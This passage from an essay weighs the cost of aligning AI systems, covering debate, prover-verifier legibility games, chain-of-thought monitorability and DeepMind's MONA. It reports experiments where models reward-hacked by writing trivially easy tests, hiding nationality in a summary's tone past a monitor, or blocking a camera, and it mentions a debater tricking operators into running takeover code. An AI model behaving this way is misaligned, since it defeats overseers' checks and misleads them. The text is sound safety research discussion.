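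Five years later, Buhl and colleagues, who favour debate, also combined it with other requirements, namely guarantees that models explore properly in training, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. They expect this combination to solve outer alignment, meaning that the training signal rewards what people really want. The list in their summary has no separate item for heuristics that nobody can defend.

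### An inherent trade-off, or a fault of black boxes

Christiano hoped that researchers would find a way to make models report their knowledge. A reviewer of his post on the forum LessWrong thought that safety and performance were probably inherently at odds. The reviewer argued that even if a judge's verdict were a perfectly safe proxy for what people want, having to aim for that verdict would reduce an AI's performance. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can apply all its knowledge directly to making them, while an AI trained through debate has to find a plan it can defend. The reviewer expected any method of extracting inaccessible information to either reduce performance in a similar way or create a new way for the system to go wrong.

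The reviewer did not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, and saw some hope in a protected period when people have an aligned superhuman AI, which they could use to set up defences, and nobody has yet deployed a dangerous unaligned one. This proposal accepts that careful developers are at a disadvantage and tries to ensure that no system can exploit it, either because the careful developers are ahead or because a law or agreement binds everyone.

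Alex Flint thought the fault lay in how developers build AI. Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes an imaginary world that has machine learning but has never discovered Newton's laws. Its scientists record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and train a network that predicts them far into the future. The network has presumably learned gravity in some sense, but nobody can read the law off its millions of weights. Also rewarding the network for believable explanations would only encourage the instrumental policy.

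According to Flint, the problem comes from searching through a vast range of possible models and judging each only by its outputs. A chopstick factory that worked this way would have one department making sticks of every shape and another that returned only a score for each. Engineers instead design aeroplanes and toothbrushes, and can say why they work. Flint concluded that people have to look inside models to tell whether they are honest, and that AI research should make more use of design.

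In the comments, Christiano agreed that the success of design in other fields was a reason for hope, but pointed out that in AI it was "being badly outperformed by search". A developer who switched to design then would also have given up capability, perhaps more than debate requires. Christiano was more optimistic about AI systems doing the designing in future, since design could then benefit from large amounts of computing power, as search does.

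Another commenter asked what would happen if people designed a learning system, understood every part of it, and then told it to read a book. The system would then contain knowledge that nobody had put there by hand. Flint accepted this but said that design should at least shape the basic architecture, and that the finished system would still search for explanations of what it observes. So the book-reading system would have a clear design but still hold heuristics it could not explain. A third commenter doubted that the planet network would have found Newton's laws, because ancient astronomers predicted the sky without them. If so, opening up an accurate model might reveal a usable table of cycles and no deeper explanation.

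### Whether a leading project has to compete

Developers with no close rivals might seem free to ignore competitive pressure. *The "AI Debate" Debate*, a forum post, mainly warns that a debater might trick the human operator into running code that takes over the world. If developers could rule that out, the post argues, they would not need to settle beforehand how well debate would work, since they could try it, adjust it, and give up if it failed. They would probably have time for this, because the post predicts that the leading one or two projects will spend at least a few months, and maybe more than a year, with AI far more dangerous than anything others have.

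A critic in the comments expected no such gap, because many groups would have very valuable AI systems well before anyone built one with general human abilities. The critic also argued that debate would have to be roughly competitive "even if you were the only AI project on earth". Debate is meant to give people honest answers good enough to keep a malicious system in check. If the answers fall well short of the knowledge that system has, people are in much the same position as if they were trying to supervise a far smarter machine directly.

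The author replied that an overseer and the system it watches could be equally capable even if neither matched systems outside the laboratory. The critic answered that developers would then have to hold back the supervised system, and doubted that this would remain stable. Neither fully persuaded the other, but the post's author became less confident about a long lead and suggested that researchers plan separately for worlds with and without one.

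The critic's point applies to unexplained knowledge. Suppose a laboratory with no rivals trains an overseer by debate and trains a second system to design accelerators, rewarding it only for how well the designs perform. The second system learns to use heuristics that the overseer's training doesn't reward, so the overseer may miss a danger that depends on them. The competition between careful and careless developers now occurs inside a single laboratory. Training both systems by debate would narrow the gap between them but produce worse accelerators. A laboratory that is a year ahead of its rivals can accept that, but one that is a week ahead probably can't.

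### Weather forecasts and proteins

Existing systems offer a partial test of the claim that those who do without unexplained knowledge lose out. Conventional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI models learn patterns from past weather, and meteorologists cannot trace an AI forecast back to physical laws in the same way.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put an AI forecasting model into operation before people could explain what it had learned. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues report in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) that the model became fully operational on 25 February 2025. In July of that year the centre added an ensemble version, which produces a set of forecasts to show the range of weather that might occur. According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*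 (2026), the new model works ten times as fast as the centre's physics-based one and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

However, ECMWF kept the physics-based model running alongside it, and the two are closer in skill than those figures suggest. Forecasters routinely correct a model's output using statistics on its past errors. The 2026 comparison found that these corrections greatly reduced the difference in skill between the two models. Most of the remaining significant differences were in near-term forecasts, where the physics-based model did better. A weather service that used only physics-based models would therefore produce forecasts much more slowly and with much more computing power, but not necessarily much less accurately.

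In Britain the Met Office has been more cautious. Its *Exploring future forecasting* describes physics-based models as the foundation of its forecasts and severe weather warnings, and AI as a complement. Its scientists are assessing Google's WeatherNext 3 in experimental settings, where forecasters can find out whether the model is useful before anyone depends on it. Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's chief AI officer, says in its *‘AI enables collaboration at a deeper level’* that AI forecasts must be "verified, transparent and demonstrably fit for purpose" before operational use. Verification is the easy part of that standard, because researchers can compare forecasts with the actual weather at thousands of places within days, and can also test a new model on past years left out of its training.

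Biologists adopted AlphaFold on similar grounds. It does not give users a chain of reasoning from a protein's chemical sequence to its shape. But in 2020 it did extremely well in CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet made public. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, so biologists know where to be careful and can measure an important structure themselves before relying on it.

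Competition favoured unexplained knowledge in both weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. A rule requiring explanations would have kept AIFS and AlphaFold out of use, and anyone who followed it would have fallen behind. If the rule had also permitted claims that people could check, both systems would have qualified. Careful people could adopt these systems as readily as careless people, so neither case shows that being careful puts people at a competitive disadvantage.

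### When the results come late

People have far fewer chances to check an AI's choices in strategy, research and public policy. If an AI chooses the better of two options 70% of the time, its users need the results of about 37 independent choices to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that it isn't just guessing. A system that makes one such choice a day, with results by the evening, would provide them in just over five weeks. A company that makes four major strategic decisions a year would need more than nine years, plus however long the last decision takes to play out, and by then the AI, the company and the market would all have changed.

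Past cases are less useful here than in meteorology. A language model's training data probably includes how famous business decisions and reforms turned out, so a good score on them may show only that it memorised the outcomes. People also see only the results of the option they chose. If a laboratory spends ten years on one line of research, it never learns what another would have produced. Christiano makes the same point about predicting a person's behaviour, which experiments can test only under conditions that somebody can create.

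People can judge a plan by early signs, such as quarterly sales for a strategy or citations for a research programme. Relying on easily checked metrics like these ruins the company run by A/B tests. An AI that chose research directions by early citations might fill a field with fashionable papers and neglect its hard problems.

Slow results also limit what competitors can gain by trusting advice that an AI cannot explain. An AI learns heuristics from outcomes. If the outcomes of thirty-year policies are too rare to check its advice against, they are also too rare to train it on directly. It can then have valuable knowledge about such policies that it cannot explain only if skills it learned on quick tasks carry over to slow ones. For instance, a system trained on millions of short negotiations might turn out to be good at diplomacy. Christiano considered this kind of transfer unreliable.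 A rival who trusts the AI on strategy gains an advantage only if the skills transfer, and more careful people can confirm that advantage only years later.

Careless actors have an advantage when progress towards their own goals can be measured quickly and effects on everyone else cannot. An advertiser learns within a day whether a message sold more pills, but the people who took them may not learn for ten years whether they did any good. An AI can become very skilled at selling by finding patterns in the daily sales figures that nobody can explain, while there is no comparable data for training another AI to protect the buyers. This illustrates Christiano's point that danger requires only that some goal be accessible, and it does not depend on skill at quick tasks transferring to slow ones.

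### Reasons to doubt the advantage

Buyers might pay extra for AI whose reasons they can check. If they did, careful developers would have an advantage of their own, and it would no longer follow that those who forgo unexplained knowledge lose out. There is some sign of such a preference. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* (2026) reports that 11% of respondents were "very confident" in forecasts from machine learning, compared with 30% for physics-based ones. But these figures measure confidence, not willingness to pay. Few members of the public could follow the physics either, so respondents may be trusting a familiar method or institution, and they could come to trust AI as its record grows. A preference among buyers also wouldn't restrain organisations that have no customers to ask for reasons, such as an army or a trading firm that uses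 the patterns it finds.

An unexplained plan may also be wrong, and a false heuristic gives no advantage to whoever acts on it. Weather forecasting illustrates the risk. In February 2026 a blizzard left 20 inches of snow on Central Park in New York. According to Simon's *AI and weather forecasts* (2026), the conventional American model forecast heavy snow several days ahead, while AI models were less certain. Simon cites University of Chicago research suggesting that AI models may miss storms with little precedent in the records. One storm is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible because the laws of physics still apply to weather that nobody has seen before, while a pattern drawn from past weather may not.

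AI forecasts can score well and still blur fronts and storm centres. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* attributes this to training models only to minimise their average error. If a storm might arrive at either of two places, a smooth compromise between them has a lower expected error than a sharp storm in one. The Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute changed the training of their own model, FastNet, so that it preserves the way energy is spread between large and small features of the atmosphere, which keeps the small features sharp. Moldovan and colleagues likewise found that physical limits on the output of ECMWF's model substantially improved its rain forecasts. In both cases, knowledge that people could explain improved an unexplained model, so a developer who ignored it would have had a weaker product.

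However, careless firms can still gain influence despite their errors. Suppose 100 firms follow plans they cannot explain, and 100 equally rich firms insist on explanations. Each unexplained plan has a 90% chance of raising a firm's capital by 30% and a 10% chance of bankrupting it. Each explained plan reliably adds 10%. After 20 plans, only about 12 of the careless firms are left, but each has about 190 times its original capital, and together they own more than three times as much as all 100 careful firms. Most of the money ends up with owners who rejected the careful approach, even though most owners would be right to prefer it. The result would change if unexplained plans failed more often, brought smaller gains, or failed together, as they might if every firm used copies of the same model.

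A careful competitor may also be able to explain a plan after somebody else has tried it. It is usually easier to work out why something succeeded than to think of it, and debaters could then cite the results. This limits how long an unexplained advantage lasts. If careful firms need six months to understand and copy each new method, they stay six months behind without falling further back.

A delay matters more when the first mover can turn it into lasting influence, as Christiano's third condition requires. A rival whose AI finds a cheaper way to make batteries may lose its lead as soon as others take one apart. But if the AI recommends buying up a region's spare electricity on twenty-year contracts, the rival keeps the electricity even if everyone understands the reason a year later. Others also can't study some methods, such as a trading pattern that its owner keeps secret. And they may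 misunderstand why something works. If the battery works because of an impurity in the factory's water, a competitor who accepts a neater explanation of its chemistry will build a battery that doesn't work.

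## How large the cost has been in experiments

A careful company can survive being slightly less capable than its careless rivals, but probably not being far less capable. Researchers have begun to measure how much capability is lost on small tasks. They train one AI model only to do well and another to do well in a way that somebody less capable can follow, then compare the two. The losses have ranged from almost nothing to most of a model's ability, and they depend heavily on how the researchers trained the second model.

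### Measuring a tax in computing

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) divides the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is the ability a model loses when developers align it. A development tax covers researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who supply feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between finishing a model's basic training and having a version aligned enough to release. Leike, then at OpenAI, gave the example of InstructGPT, an early model that learned to follow instructions from human feedback. He roughly guessed that aligning it cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. The process took about nine months the first time, and OpenAI later cut it to three by reusing code and data.

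Debate training would also raise the last two taxes, since developers would have to set up the game and recruit judges, but better tools and more practice can reduce both taxes. The dispute over unexplained knowledge is mainly about performance.

Researchers had usually measured a performance tax by the drop in a model's test scores. Leike preferred to measure it by how much more computing the model needs, when it answers questions, to get back to its score before alignment. If it needs *T*% more, the tax is *T*%.

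One way to use the extra computing is best-of-*n*, where the model writes *n* answers and a person or program picks the best. An aligned model that always needs best-of-2 to match an unaligned one has a tax of 100%. If it needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 4 × 10%, or 40%. That figure is correct if the four attempts are in addition to an ordinary first one. If the first attempt counts as one of the four, the tax is 30%.

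A tax can also be negative, meaning that alignment makes a model more useful. When people compared answers, they preferred those from an aligned InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This was commercially fortunate, because Leike thought even a 10% tax might be too much in a competitive market.

### When more computing cannot help

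Leike's measure of the tax works only if developers can choose to restore the lost score with extra computing. Under a capability ceiling, the restricted model stays behind however much they spend.

Two models' scores alone don't show whether more attempts could make up for a restriction. Suppose an unrestricted model solves 80% of a set of problems and a restricted one solves 60%. The restricted model might have a 60% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Two independent attempts would then include a correct answer 84% of the time, so doubling the compute would more than make up the loss if somebody could pick out the correct answer. But the model might instead solve the same 60% of problems every time. More attempts wouldn't help then, because the remaining problems need knowledge that the restriction excludes.

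To find out whether more computing can make up for the restriction, researchers have to keep adding it and check whether the restricted model catches up with the unrestricted one. If its score levels off too low, the restriction may impose a limit that more computing can't overcome, although poor training can produce the same result. Best-of-*n* also needs a judge who can recognise the best answer. A judge who rejects a plan because it rests on an unexplained heuristic will reject it however many times the model proposes it.

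### A small verifier for school mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured a gap of about this size at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, began to solve each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Paid checkers, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as training went on.

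To keep the solutions readable, the researchers set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then practised a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and a sneaky role, in which it was rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing. The next round's verifier trained on those solutions too, which made it harder to fool. In the main experiment, training the verifier before the game had taken a thousandth as much computing as training the prover.

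Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people checked its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, it solved far more problems correctly than the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and its solutions were just as easy to check. The small verifier was therefore a reasonable substitute for a person with little time. The sneaky prover's errors also became harder for people to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study that may have had design flaws.

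The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called this gap a legibility tax, but they did not test whether more computing would remove it. They used best-of-*n* only to assess the verifier, on problems for which the prover had produced both correct and incorrect solutions. This excluded every problem the prover never solved, so the test could not have revealed a limit on what the prover could solve.

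A tax is nonetheless the more likely explanation. Every problem in the set has a short solution that a schoolchild could follow, so none of the missing answers depended on knowledge that nobody can explain. The training method probably caused part of the loss. The prover had to use the same text both to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. A single network also played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because practice in the sneaky role interfered with it.

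The verifier's size also mattered. With a verifier that had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the provers solved many problems, but their solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a verifier can be too weak for the task altogether, though they could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. If they are right, the loss will grow as AI systems move further ahead of the people who judge them, unless those people get help.

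### Separating the solver from the translator

As a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model find the answer by any method and having a second make its working readable. Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, tried this in February 2026. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, then left it unchanged. A translator learned to rewrite the solver's working to convince a small verifier, while keeping the same final answer. A sneaky translator again tried to pass off wrong answers, and the researchers gave it the right answer so that it could avoid it.

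They used much smaller models than OpenAI did. The solver and translator had 7 billion parameters each, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. The results on 1,024 test problems were as follows.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, which is good evidence that the older loss was a tax. The new method still requires extra computation because the system writes out every solution twice. If both versions were the same length, the tax on Leike's measure would be about 100%, but the translations became shorter during training, so the true figure may be lower. Developers also have to train a translator and a verifier, so part of the burden has moved from performance to development.

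This comparison may understate how well the older method performs, because Kim and Lee's version had to write its final solution without reasoning first. They acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of its low score, and it might explain why their gap was so much wider than OpenAI's.

The 56.9% figure counts correct final answers, whether or not anybody could check the solution. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They judged from samples that the text had become more structured, and they saw little improvement when they tried an even smaller verifier. Both prover-verifier studies also relied on known answers during training. Developers want scalable oversight mainly for questions whose answers they do not know, and they could not train a verifier this way for those questions.

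Kim and Lee's definition of faithfulness also limits what their experiment can show. They count a translation as faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, so the translator may discard the solver's reasoning and find its own. This does no harm in school mathematics, where a valid new argument is as good as the original. But suppose the solver is the factory AI from earlier, which predicts from a pattern in its sensor readings that pump 7 will fail. The translator has to argue for pump 7, and if there is no valid argument, it can still earn a reward by inventing one that convinces the verifier. The verifier learns to reject wrong answers, but "pump 7" is right. The experiment would then show no loss of accuracy and a convincing explanation for every answer, although nobody had learned why the pump was going to fail.

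### Letting a smaller model think for longer

Developers can also look for signs of trouble in a model's chain of thought, the long private text in which modern reasoning models work on a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports how well a second model, called the monitor, can predict facts about the first model's behaviour from the material it is given. For example, the researchers might add a hint to a question and ask the monitor whether the model used it. Their 13 evaluations also cover cheating, bias and flattery. Monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than those that saw only actions and final answers.

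Larger models do more calculation for each word they write, so they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. To measure this effect, the researchers trained a family of models using amounts of pretraining compute that varied by a factor of about 100, and let each model reason for different lengths of time. They measured ability by the average score on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (a school mathematics competition) and programming problems from the contest site CodeForces.

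A small model that reasoned for a long time could roughly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The small model used more computing in total, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The tax can also take the form of lower performance. If developers would otherwise use the extra computing to let the large model reason for longer, choosing the small model means slightly lower scores but much better monitoring.

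Asking the model questions afterwards may take less extra computing. The researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint, and gave the monitor the new chain of thought as well. This improved the monitor's predictions, especially for models that had reasoned little the first time. The models' answers alone helped less, which suggests that their private reasoning contained things they did not tell the user. Developers need to ask only when something looks suspicious. If follow-up questions took as much computing as the original task and developers asked them in one case out of 20, they would add only 5% to the computing used.

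These results cover a narrow range. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend. The ability tests resembled the training tasks, and the comparison ignored how long users would wait for an answer. Researchers can also match a small model with a large one only at levels of ability that both can reach, so the comparison can measure a tax but gives no information about tasks the small model could never do, however long it reasoned.

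Monitoring is also less demanding than explanation. If the factory AI writes "the readings for pump 7 look wrong, so I'll send the engineers there first", a monitor can see that the AI used a heuristic instead of just following the manufacturer's schedule, but the engineers still don't know what is wrong with the readings. A monitorability tax is therefore what people give up to find out which knowledge an AI is using. To enforce a strict rule against unexplained knowledge, they would have to give up that knowledge as well.

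### Approving one step at a time

The strict rule is closer to a method from Google DeepMind that restricts what an agent learns to do. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They were most concerned about hacks that take several steps, because each step can look harmless.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. If an odd first move makes a large reward possible ten moves later, training reinforces that move whether or not anybody understands the connection. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, cuts this link. At each step the agent tries to maximise

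*rᴵ* + *rᴬ*,

where *rᴵ* is the immediate reward and *rᴬ* is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step. It has no incentive to learn an inscrutable plan, even a harmless one that works extremely well.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three tasks.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
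|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write a program that passes them | Writing tests so easy that a bad program passes | Writing programs that do better on separate, high-quality tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone | Hiding the nationality in the tone of the summary | Deciding without regard to nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocking the camera to push in a second box | Pushing in one box |

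In the programming task, whether MONA lowered performance, and by how much, depends on the score used. The MONA model earned less of the reward measured in training than the ordinarily trained model, but its programs worked better. The ordinarily trained model had partly learned to make the tests easy. A company that looked only at the measured reward would have wrongly concluded that MONA reduced performance. The researchers had told the model to start out as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a normal model.

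In the loan task, the researchers limited how well a model could score without using nationality. In their invented data, the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Thinking longer could not close this gap, because the rest of the application did not contain the missing information. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and ordinary training exceeded it. The ordinary model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then to reject applications with negative summaries. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this.

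In this case, people would gladly give up the extra performance because they know what the excluded information is and have decided that nobody should use it. Excluding an unexplained pattern that predicts liver failure would produce the same kind of gap between the two scores, but people would want that performance back.

MONA also requires developers to give up judging by results, a method that helped meteorologists accept AI forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues tried letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task after each summary, and used the outcome as the approval. The model soon learned to slip nationality into the tone of its summaries again, because such summaries led to better-scoring decisions. The protection works only if approval depends on whether a step seems sensible to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

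Developers can relax the method by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead for itself. In the box task, longer planning tended to improve performance but also made the agent more likely to block the camera. When the overseer's estimates were poor, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task at all. The researchers could still find a planning length at which it performed well without cheating. In a real task, however, developers might not know that length, and letting the agent plan further ahead to regain ability would increase the risk.

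### How far approval can take an agent

A MONA agent can do better than its overseer. Suppose an expert can accurately estimate how well things would go if the expert took over after a given step. Farquhar and colleagues use a standard result in reinforcement learning to prove that an agent will do at least as well as the expert alone if it always picks the step with the highest total of immediate reward and estimated future reward. The agent can do better because the expert might think of only five possible moves, while the agent can search through a hundred and choose the one the expert would rate highest. The proof does not establish how large the improvement will be, and it assumes accurate estimates and perfect training.

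Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37 as an example of what might be lost. AlphaGo played it in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who could not see its value would not have approved it, so it would have been difficult or impossible for a MONA agent to learn.

Filan (2025), interviewing MONA co-author David Lindner on AXRP, thought the example was less damaging than it looks. Lee thought about the move for a long time rather than dismissing it, and commentators found it unusual but weren't sure it was wrong. Filan thought some new openings discovered by Go programs were better examples, because they look bad until somebody plays them out. Even then, looking ten moves ahead in a game of about 200 moves is often enough to see why they work.

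Lindner replied that a team of experts could debate a surprising move before deciding whether to approve it. He still expected the agent to miss some exceptionally good moves, but thought MONA could take it well beyond human level because people are much better at judging ideas than at having them. He often recognised excellent research proposals from students that he would never have thought of himself. His argument is plausible for ideas whose merits are clear once stated, but gives less reason for optimism about heuristics, whose merits may stay hidden even after the AI has proposed acting on them.

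Real overseers will also be less reliable than the ones in the proof. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the box task with a model trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer.

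That looks like an enormous loss, but its cause is unclear. Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiment used about a million. More training might have restored the ability, or it might have led the agent to cheat. The learned overseer may also have been too weak for the agent to learn much from it. In that case, the agent may not have cheated simply because it lacked the skill, since an agent that can hardly push one box into a hole is unlikely to discover how to push in two. Chance may also have affected the results, because most of the configurations had only one run.

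### Testing knowledge that nobody can explain

None of these experiments measured what happens when an AI has to do without knowledge that people can't understand, because none of the tasks required such knowledge. People can explain the answers to the school mathematics problems, including the many that language models generated, and to the science questions, competition problems and programming tasks that OpenAI used. In MONA's tasks, the models sometimes hid what they were doing, but a person who is told about the easy tests, the gloomy summaries or the blocked camera understands at once what the model did.

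The measured losses may be larger than the real capability loss because early methods were crude, as the improvement from separating solver and translator suggests. But they may also be smaller, because a translator can always find a readable solution to a school problem, while a heuristic may not have a readable version.

A better test needs a task where AI beats people for reasons they cannot fully follow, but where researchers can still measure success. Filan proposed using Go. A program about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, a good player but far below professional level, would supply the approval for training a new program with MONA. Researchers would then measure how far the new program surpassed its overseer. Lindner liked the idea, and both thought somebody outside a large laboratory could do it with open-source software.

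Researchers could measure the tax by playing the new program against one trained in the usual way. If the new program won 10% of games with equal computing and 50% with 30 times as much, the tax would be 2,900%, the extra computing it needs to match its opponent. They could then retrain it with a stronger overseer, or let the overseer look ten moves ahead, to see how much of the tax better judgement removes.

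Go is less suitable for finding a ceiling because its rules are fully known. In principle, a program could always make up for missing knowledge by calculating the best move, even if this took an absurd amount of computing. Calculation can't replace heuristics learned from the world in this way. For example, no amount of calculation will tell a model how a drug affects the liver if the model cannot use what it learned from patients.

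An experiment on medical records would come closer to the disputed case. Researchers could train a model on old records until it predicts liver failure better than doctors, and hold back the outcomes of a later group of patients. They would then make three versions of the model. The first would report its predictions. The second would earn rewards only for predictions that a judge accepted after hearing the arguments for and against, without seeing any results. The third would earn rewards the same way, except that the judge could also see how often the model's earlier predictions had come true.

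Suppose that, with the same number of false alarms, the first version identifies 80 of every 100 patients who later develop liver failure, the second identifies 50, and the third 78. Requiring an explanation would miss 30 more patients than the first version does, while accepting a good track record would miss two more. The researchers would next give the second version longer debates, more attempts and a translator. If it reached 80 with ten times the computing, the loss would be a 900% tax on computing. If it levelled off at 55, that would be evidence of a ceiling, at least for that judge and those methods.

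They would need two further checks. One is to repeat the experiment with a disease whose early signs doctors can already explain. If the second version also did badly there, the problem would be the training, not the lack of an explanation. The other is to test all three versions at hospitals whose records were not in the original data. The first version might have done well because of a quirk in the old records, such as a form that doctors filled in only when they were already worried about a patient's liver. If so, its advantage would disappear at the new hospitals, and the judge would have been right to reject its predictions.

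## How much of what AI knows can reach people

Requiring an explanation for the liver-failure predictions makes doctors miss patients only while they cannot understand the pattern behind the predictions. If the model could teach doctors the pattern, they could keep the rule without missing those patients. They would also miss fewer patients if a judge could tell good predictions from bad ones without learning the pattern, as a juror can decide a patent dispute without becoming an engineer. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly in separate experiments.

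The results depend on what the judges lacked at the start. A judge may lack information, such as a document that only the debaters have read. A judge may also lack skill, and be unable to work through the whole problem in the time available despite having seen everything and understood each part. A judge who lacks a concept would still miss the point with all the information and unlimited time. The dispute over unexplained knowledge is about missing concepts, so success with judges who only needed a document or more time does little to settle it.

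### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network nevertheless came to represent many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players don't use and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

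For every chess position, AlphaZero's network produces a list of internal numbers called activations. The program searches ahead and chooses the line of play it rates highest. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along the chosen line with those along worse lines from the same search. They looked for a set of weights that would combine the activations into a single score, higher at each step of the chosen line than at the matching step of the worse ones. They kept as many weights as possible at zero to leave out anything irrelevant. The resulting weights represent something that distinguishes the chosen line from the worse ones, and researchers don't need to know in advance what it is.

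Many of the candidate concepts were already familiar to players or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tested whether another AI could learn them. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether activations from AlphaZero's own games accounted for each remaining concept better than activations from grandmasters' games did. This eliminated 27.1% of the concepts that were left.

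The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried a new set. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
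| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because four people are too few for firm conclusions. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the puzzles had strange answers, and so looked harder for strange moves. A control group could have tested this by studying AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions. The researchers made that comparison with the AI students, which improved much more when they practised on a concept's own positions than on random ones.

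A strong player can understand the whole idea behind one of the puzzles once somebody points it out. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

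The concept this puzzle shares with the others is harder to describe. Schut and colleagues describe it as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of pieces, but warn that their description may not capture it fully. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. People may therefore be able to learn a concept from examples even when nobody can define it. A rule that required written grounds would exclude such a concept, but one that accepted an expert's trained judgement might allow it.

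The study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. It searched only for concepts that a simple weighted sum could represent, and kept only those that another network learned quickly. The 97.6% of concepts it discarded included familiar ideas, so that figure doesn't measure unteachable knowledge. The pupils ranked in the top 0.004% of rated players, and a judge of ordinary skill might learn nothing from the same puzzles.

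### Years of practice against Go programs

Go professionals have had years to learn from AI. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They found that move quality improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that were new to the records, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

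Other changes could have improved professional Go over the same period, but two further studies make AI the most likely cause. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that move quality was roughly stable until a free program of the new kind came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years, with younger players gaining most. Another study compared players who could use such programs with players in the South Korean army who could not, and found that only those with access improved significantly.

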